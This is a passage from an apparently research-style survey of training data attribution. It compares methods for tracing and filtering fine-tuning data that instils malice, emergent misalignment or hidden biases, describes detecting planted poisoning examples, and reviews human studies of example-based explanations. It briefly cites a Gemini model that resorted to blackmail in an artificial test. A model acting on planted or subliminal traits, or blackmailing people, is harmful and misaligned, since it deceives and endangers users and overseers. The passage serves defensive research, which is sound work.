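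Kowal and colleagues derive both methods from Concept Influence by replacing the Hessian, and then the matrix that links the two examples' representations, with the identity matrix. This simplification is so drastic that the derivation explains why the formulas look alike better than it shows that the scores will agree. The two methods, which need less computation, did well when the harmful data resembled the behaviour, as with medical advice and opinions. On the mathematics data, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum does not look malicious, so the text's latent representation reveals little about what training on it will do. Concept Influence still worked there, which is the best evidence in the study that the gradients are worth computing.

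The scores are slow to compute, however. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with the Vector Filter. The Concept Influence figure excludes the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian. At these rates, a million examples would take about two weeks with Concept Influence and about 16 hours with the Vector Filter.

Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples by the features of a sparse autoencoder, to see what the influential examples had in common. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, standard influence functions selected features such as "legal terms" and "tax relief", while Concept Influence selected features related to criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. The two methods' scores measure different quantities, so it means little that the top feature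 for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature for standard influence functions. The results of removing groups of examples are more persuasive, because the groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the malice scores more when removed.

The ranking of the methods changed on ordinary data. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The Vector Filter, the method that was 20 times faster, gave the best result. Training on only the 5% of examples it rated safest produced the same instruction-following score with a malice score of 0.8. Some of that improvement may come from using less data, since malice rose with the amount of training.

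### Asking a language model to read the data

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested a method that, unlike those above, involves reading the training texts for meaning. They had Gemini 3 Flash read every document and rate how likely it was to encourage a given behaviour. The training data combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove, then retrained the model and asked it eight questions 100 times each.

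| How the documents were chosen | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence scores (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Similarity of latent changes | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0.00% |

With 800 answers per model, the gap of 1.8 percentage points between influence scores and random removal is about what chance could produce. The influence scores identified more financial examples than random choice, and slightly more than the fourth method in the table, which compares how fine-tuning shifted the latent representations of documents and of queries. But the examples they missed were apparently harmful enough to sustain the behaviour.

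The probe ranks documents by their position along a learned direction, so it is essentially a Vector Filter. Its success fits Kowal and colleagues' finding that such filters work when the harmful data look harmful. Standard influence functions did much worse in this study than in Kowal and colleagues' tests, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Rosser and Lee did not test Concept Influence.

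Bad financial advice was easy for the language model to recognise. Rosser and Lee then tested seven broader habits that appear when fine-tuning turns OLMo 3 7B into an assistant, such as using bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 fine-tuning documents, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For nearly every habit, no method did convincingly better than removing documents at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with words like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the highest-scoring 10% did not make such wording any rarer in the model's answers.

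Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Removing the documents selected by the probe or the language model reduced refusals, and adding such documents to a data set of coding problems restored refusals.

Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned the habits in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. This is a more likely reason for the other failures than bad scores. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, and the model kept using bold type after Rosser and Lee stripped it from all the training documents. If this explanation is right, no ranking of the fine-tuning documents could identify a cause to remove. It is still tentative, because the experiment used one small model and 1% of the usual fine-tuning data.

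The compute required also depends on how many behaviours a developer wants to trace. EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200 graphics processors, but most of that work was preparation that can be reused for every behaviour. A language model must reread all the documents for each behaviour, and over several behaviours it used the most compute of any method. A probe used far less than either. Retraining took more compute than all the scoring, so a developer who tries several filters will save little compute by choosing a faster score.

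### Traits that no single document reveals

Reading the training examples can't reveal the source of an unwanted behaviour if none of them looks suspicious. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, and the student can pick up unwanted traits along with the skills. Anthropic describes an extreme case, subliminal learning, in which a student came to prefer owls after training on sequences of numbers from a teacher that preferred owls. Subliminal learning happens only if the teacher and student share the same base model.

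Deleting documents may be the wrong way to remove such traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that confused dates and resorted to blackmail in an artificial test. For both traits, they found small sets of prompts for which replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The relevant quantity is therefore the difference between the two answers' influence scores, rather than either score alone.

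Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied this problem in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), using data from a teacher model with a known hidden bias. They accept that having language models read the data can work well when the behaviour is obvious, but expect it to be harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the whole data set. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, the biases concern Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, and every biased answer was paired with an unbiased one from a clean teacher.

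Barlark reports that the student mentioned the subject of the bias 63% of the time. The researchers then replaced 1% of the biased documents with their clean counterparts, using different methods to choose which documents to replace.

| How the documents were chosen | Mention rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language model | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, a new method from the study | 31% |

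If these second-hand figures are right, this is the clearest case of training data attribution finding something that people cannot find by reading the data. MAGIC computes exact derivatives through the whole training run, so it can detect an effect that is not visible in the text. The comparison does not include ordinary influence functions, so their usefulness for such traits is unknown.

The result is also surprising, because a signal spread evenly over thousands of documents should not fall by half when 1% of them change. Perhaps a few documents carry much of the signal, or perhaps the chosen twins shift the student in the opposite direction. Barlark also reports the study's caveats. The methods were slow and expensive, the artificial data made the effects of changes unusually easy to estimate, and preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

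A preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), gives separate evidence that influence scores can work on data without readable content. Long and Paulo fine-tuned language models on lists of random numbers that did not come from a teacher model. They changed which animal the models named as their favourite by excluding numbers with particular influence scores from the loss, a selection no reader could have made. But the most effective numbers differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same training procedure, as did MAGIC's rankings of arithmetic texts.

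Methods that need less computation may be enough if the aim is only to learn what the hidden bias is. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) uses a separate model to turn each text in a suspect data set into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. It then compares the average embedding with the average for a clean model's answers to the same prompts. With a clean version of the same teacher, a term related to the bias was among the 20 closest candidates in almost all cases. With an unknown teacher, the method did less well but still much better than chance.

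Averaging works because random variation cancels while a consistent shift remains. If the bias moves each document by a tenth of a standard deviation in the same direction, the shift is too small to detect in a single document. But the difference between the averages of two sets of 4,000 documents each has a standard error of 0.022 standard deviations, so the shift is more than four times that error. The method identifies the topic but not which documents to remove. It also cannot tell whether the data favour or oppose the topic, and it was tested on data sets in which every document came from the biased teacher.

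*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single direction in the latent space carries most of the effect of subliminal learning in two open models. Methods based on directions therefore look promising for hidden traits. But a developer would first have to know the direction, and the experiments with mathematics data show that a harmful effect on the model is not always visible in the representations of the training texts.

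### Planted examples

An outsider who contributes to a fine-tuning set may plant a few examples meant to make the model misbehave, and the defender usually does not know what they look like. To find them, Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, computes influence scores before and after reversing the meaning of the texts. A training example that teaches a model to recognise praise should help with "I loved this film" but stop helping, or do harm, when the sentence becomes "I hated this film". Li flags examples whose influence is strong and stays the same after the reversal, because their effect evidently does not depend on meaning.

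Unlike a text search for known phrases, the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack. But harmless examples may also have effects that do not depend on meaning, for instance if they mainly teach the format of an answer, so a flagged example still needs inspection and is not proof of tampering.

Examining latent representations can be a simpler defence, because it requires neither gradients nor a Hessian. When Koh and Liang altered training photographs by amounts too small to see, the pixels moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a photograph and the centre of its class, but in the network's latent space the photographs moved by about as much as that average distance. Koh and Liang note that a defender might detect such changes by examining the latent space. SimplEx's residual and the credibility score from *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* also helped to detect unusual queries,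 using latent representations alone.

### Choosing demonstrations for robots

Many robots learn tasks by imitating recorded human demonstrations. The loss measures how closely the robot's network copies each recorded movement, but the developer cares whether the robot completes the task. Small errors can build up over a long sequence of movements, so a demonstration can lower the loss and still make the robot less reliable.

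The Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses influence functions to trace a robot's successes and failures to individual demonstrations. Its method, CUPID, scores demonstrations by their influence on the robot's performance, so a developer can drop the harmful ones or select the most useful. Agia applies it to collections of mixed quality, demonstrations that use different strategies for the same task, and data with misleading correlations, on simulated and real robots.

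A person watching the recordings could remove clumsy demonstrations without the scores. The scores are more useful when every demonstration looks competent but one strategy fails when the robot tries it alone, because the recordings do not show that failure. The robot has to attempt the task many times to measure how often it fails. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 15 percentage points after ten attempts and 5 after 100. On a physical robot, those attempts may take more resources than the influence calculation.

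## Do examples help people more than feature scores do?

Most people who use a model's predictions, such as doctors and loan officers, cannot change its training data. They can only decide whether to follow a prediction, and an explanation is supposed to help them decide. Some researchers ask people which explanations they like. Others test whether people can predict the model's output, or whether they make better decisions with the model's help, including rejecting its errors. An explanation that does well on one of these tests may do poorly on another. Someone who knows that a model calls every animal in the snow a wolf can predict its answers without being able to recognise a wolf. A doctor may like being shown a similar past case, even if it leads them to accept a wrong diagnosis.

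### Opinions

Crabbé and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often found examples more insightful than feature scores. They also surveyed ten clinicians about one explanation from SimplEx, which describes a patient as a mixture of reference patients. A model had predicted that a patient called Joe would die of prostate cancer. SimplEx gave a weight of 66% to Bill, who had died of it, and 34% to Max, who had survived. It also showed how much each of Bill's and Max's features mattered in relating them to Joe. The clinicians rated five statements from 0 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

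| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values of the weights are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Giving all reference patients equal weights loses valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients more or less similar | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| It is important that clinicians can choose the reference patients | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had not died of his cancer, this would cast doubt on the prediction for Joe | 6 | 1 | 3 |

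Support was strongest for information about features, which suggests that these clinicians wanted it together with the examples. They were divided on choosing the reference patients, although Crabbé and colleagues present this freedom as a main advantage of SimplEx. The researchers also conclude that most of the clinicians thought equal weights would hide valuable information, but only five of the ten did.

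The clinicians gave opinions about a single case. They did not compare SimplEx with ordinary feature scores or make any decisions that anyone could check. Even if they were a random sample of their profession, support from 6 out of 10 would be compatible with true support anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested both what people thought of explanations and what they learned from them. Their 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

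In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong half the time. Participants therefore could not do well just by working out the right answer themselves.

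The study compared five methods, including LIME and a network that gives each input the class of its closest prototype. For the prototype network, participants saw the closest prototype, such as another film review, along with scores for the features that made the input similar to it. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| Test | Accuracy before | Change with LIME | Change with prototypes |
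|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both tests | 62.7% | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Income, both tests | 70.7% | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Forward test, both data sets | 69.7% | +5.7 ± 9.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 |
| Counterfactual test, both data sets | 63.1% | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |

LIME helped with the income data, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input. But these are the only two statistically significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The differences between LIME and prototypes are also too small, given the margins of error, to show that either is better. The prototypes also came with feature scores and belonged to a different network from the one LIME explained, so the study does not purely compare examples with features.

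Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. On the income data, LIME averaged 5.4 and prototypes 4.2, the lowest of the five methods, so people do not always prefer examples. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that the ratings predicted whether an explanation helped. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in correct predictions for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income. A modest relationship is still possible, but these results are a good reason not to treat the clinicians' approval of SimplEx as evidence that they would understand the model better.

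### Accepting and rejecting labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to decide whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. One test used ImageNet photographs, which show all kinds of animals and objects, and the other used photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the network's label and its confidence. Depending on their group, some also saw one of these:

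- a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the regions that most support the label
- a heatmap from a program that highlights the most prominent object and ignores the classifier
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that were nearest to the query in latent space.

The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly. Another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were photographs that the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. These are the average shares of correct decisions:

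| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Neighbours helped on ImageNet because people could often see that the neighbours did not match the query. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Few people know dog breeds well enough to notice such differences. The method also makes wrong labels look plausible, because it returns the photographs in the predicted class that most resemble the query.

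The two tests differ less than the table suggests. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs with correct and incorrect labels in realistic proportions, meaning most labels were correct. On dog breeds, people shown neighbours did best, at 82.9%. Automatically accepting every label above a certain confidence scored 81.1%, and people shown heatmaps or confidence alone scored lower.

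This reversal may be partly because explanations made people more willing to accept labels, which Nguyen and colleagues observed for every method except the heatmap that ignores the classifier. Suppose one group accepts 80% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones, while a more trusting group accepts 90% and 60%. If the network is right 80% of the time, the more trusting group decides correctly in 80% of cases and the other group in 76%. If the network is right only a third of the time, the more trusting group decides correctly in 57% of cases and the other group in 67%. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide over-reliance, the tendency to follow a model when it is wrong. On the altered dog photographs, where every label was wrong, people did best with no explanation at all.

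On ImageNet, however, people shown neighbours did about 4 percentage points better than people shown confidence alone, on both ordinary and altered photographs. Greater trust cannot explain a gain on both, so the neighbours must have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones.

Before each question, every participant, including those in the heatmap groups, saw three random training photographs of the predicted class. The study therefore measured how much the nearest examples add to random ones. The heatmap that ignores the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM, so any benefit from the heatmaps probably did not come from information about the network.

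Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who used neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. This is weak evidence because the groups were tiny and each consisted of people who already knew its method well, rather than people assigned at random.

### Noticing the model's errors

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at why people follow wrong predictions. They asked 26 people, most experienced in machine learning, to think aloud as they worked. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies.

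Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's predictions, 6 of which were wrong. For eight of the cases, participants also saw LIME scores. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest training examples, with the true answer and the model's prediction for each.

The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's counts. The last column averages the two columns before it, weighted by how often the models were right and wrong on ordinary test data. They were right 80.8% of the time on income and 75.4% on biographies.

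| Task and explanation | Accuracy in the study | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | At the model's usual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, LIME | 61% | 86% | 18% | 73% |
| Income, examples | 71% | 91% | 38% | 81% |
| Biographies, LIME | 64% | 89% | 23% | 73% |
| Biographies, examples | 71% | 85% | 49% | 76% |

Working alone, participants were right 61% of the time on income and 60% on biographies. On the cases the model got wrong, they were right 41% and 47% of the time. LIME scores cut their accuracy on those cases roughly in half, which shows clear over-reliance, while examples left it almost unchanged.

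In Chen and colleagues' study, people with examples outperformed both people alone and the model alone, but the model was right only 62.5% of the time because the researchers had deliberately included many errors. At the models' usual accuracy, people with examples would roughly match the model, and people with LIME scores would do worse than the model. This calculation assumes that rarer errors wouldn't change how people respond to right and wrong predictions.

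Examples helped mostly by exposing the model's errors on similar cases. When the model was wrong about the query, participants gave the right answer 20 times out of 23 if it was also wrong about both neighbours, but only 9 times out of 33 if it was right about both. The model was wrong about the query every time it was wrong about both neighbours, so errors on both were a reliable warning sign.

The LIME explanations included no such record of errors, and adding one might have helped people just as much as the examples did. Chen and colleagues also chose the neighbours by comparing the inputs, without using the model, so any other model trained on the same data would have had the same neighbours. The experiment therefore gives good reason to show people how a model performed on similar cases, but it provides little evidence about whether people benefit from knowing how the model represents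 those cases.

The recordings suggest other reasons why people relied too much on LIME. Highlighted words drew participants' attention away from the rest of a biography, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". Examples let people form their own opinion first and sometimes taught them something new. One participant recognised an organisation that also appeared in an example biography, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

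However, when participants had been wrong on their own and the model was right, they accepted its correction less often with examples than with LIME (67% versus 71% on the income task and 58% versus 72% on the biography task).

Chen and colleagues tested 13 people per task and call their statistical analysis exploratory. They also did not test predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much the examples helped beyond the predictions alone. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin with the opposite result, in which feature scores did more than examples to help people rely on a model appropriately. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of examples, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

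### People who saw influential examples

Most of these experiments used similar examples or prototypes. Chen and colleagues considered influence functions but chose nearest neighbours because they were simpler. The user study of AIDE is an exception. AIDE starts from influence scores, then favours examples that also resemble the query and differ from one another. It sorts the examples by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the same label.

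Nematov and colleagues showed AIDE's explanations for a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction to 33 volunteers, who ranged from master's students to professors. Thirty-one agreed that the explanation helped them understand the correct prediction, compared with 26 for the wrong one and 24 for the ambiguous one. Fewer agreed, then, for the predictions that people would most need explained. All 33 said that the contrast between groups of examples improved their understanding.

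The volunteers gave only opinions, and Hase and Bansal's results show that these may reveal little. Nematov and colleagues left out competing methods because volunteers might have guessed which one the researchers favoured. That concern is reasonable, but without the comparison nobody knows whether similar examples chosen without influence scores would have pleased the volunteers just as much.

A better test could build on one of the paper's cases, in which a classifier mistook a fish for a dog. The influential training photographs on both sides of the decision contained people. Nematov and colleagues suspected that the classifier associated people with dogs, and they found other misclassified photographs of fish with people in them. An experiment could give volunteers the same examples and count how many discover the cause.

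### Why results for similar examples may not carry over

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people rejected wrong labels when the neighbours looked different from the query. This reasoning fails with influential examples, which do not have to look like the query. Koh and Liang found that training photographs of dogs helped a network recognise a fish. Someone who expects the examples to resemble the fish might see the dogs and reject a correct prediction.

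Influential examples can also be too general to explain a particular output, because the same outliers often rank highly for many queries. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) describes this problem in models that generate music, where earlier studies found that a few training items rank as the most influential for almost every output. A user would see nearly the same songs offered as an explanation, whatever the model composed.

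The paper proposes splitting each score into influence on the whole model, on a group of similar outputs, and on one output alone. Showing people only the last part would make the lists more specific, but it would leave out real influence. In every case in the paper, a non-negligible part of the total was not specific to one output.

Tools that retrieve similar music avoid this problem because they measure similarity rather than influence. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) compared numerical representations of audio to find training clips similar to a generator's output, and validated the method in a listening study. Such a study can show whether people hear the retrieved clips as similar, but listeners cannot judge influence by ear. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) notes that similarity cannot by itself establish how a training work influenced an output.

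An example can convince someone for a reason that has nothing to do with why the model made its prediction. Suppose a network detects pneumonia partly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. For a new patient from that hospital, it retrieves the image of an earlier patient with confirmed pneumonia, which has the same mark and a similar shadow on the lung. The doctor notices the shadows and accepts the prediction for a sound medical reason that the network did not use. The next image from that scanner may show the mark but no pneumonia, and the doctor now trusts the network too much.

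An accurate influence score would not remove this danger, because it would not show whether the shadow or the mark was responsible. Feature scores for the retrieved image could help if they highlighted the mark.

### A fair comparison

To find out whether influential examples help people more than feature scores do, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to different explanations of the same model's predictions on the same queries. One group should see only the prediction and the model's confidence. Another should see random training examples of the predicted class, as a placebo. If random examples help as much as influential ones, the benefit does not come from selecting examples by influence.

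Another group should see the most similar examples. For many of the queries, the most similar and the most influential examples should differ, because otherwise both groups would see nearly the same pictures. The researchers should also check the influence scores by retraining, since a poor result could come from inaccurate scores and not from the idea of showing people influential examples.

All groups in a study need the same information besides the explanations themselves. If people who see examples also learn the true labels and the model's past errors, people who see feature scores should learn about those errors too. The study should report participants' accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong predictions, so that readers can calculate overall accuracy at a realistic error rate.

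The task should also suit the explanation. Influence scores concern the training data, so asking developers to find the cause of an error is probably a better test than asking doctors to decide about one patient. Participants could propose corrections to the data, and researchers could retrain the model to see which ones work.

An experiment comparing examples with feature scores needs many people. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet test, the standard deviation of users' accuracy was about 8 percentage points. At that level, a study needs about 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. On dog breeds, where the standard deviation was about 11 points, it needs about 75 per group. A comparison of five groups would need 200 to 375 participants, and more if the researchers wanted to study right and wrong predictions separately.

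Chen, Johnson and colleagues observe that this expense leads many researchers to test only a few explanation methods, often chosen arbitrarily. They propose first using SimEvals, which trains a program to do the participants' task with the same information the participants would see. If the program cannot find a model's errors from a set of influential examples, people will probably struggle too. If it can, researchers still need to run an experiment with people, who may overlook a pattern that the program finds easily.
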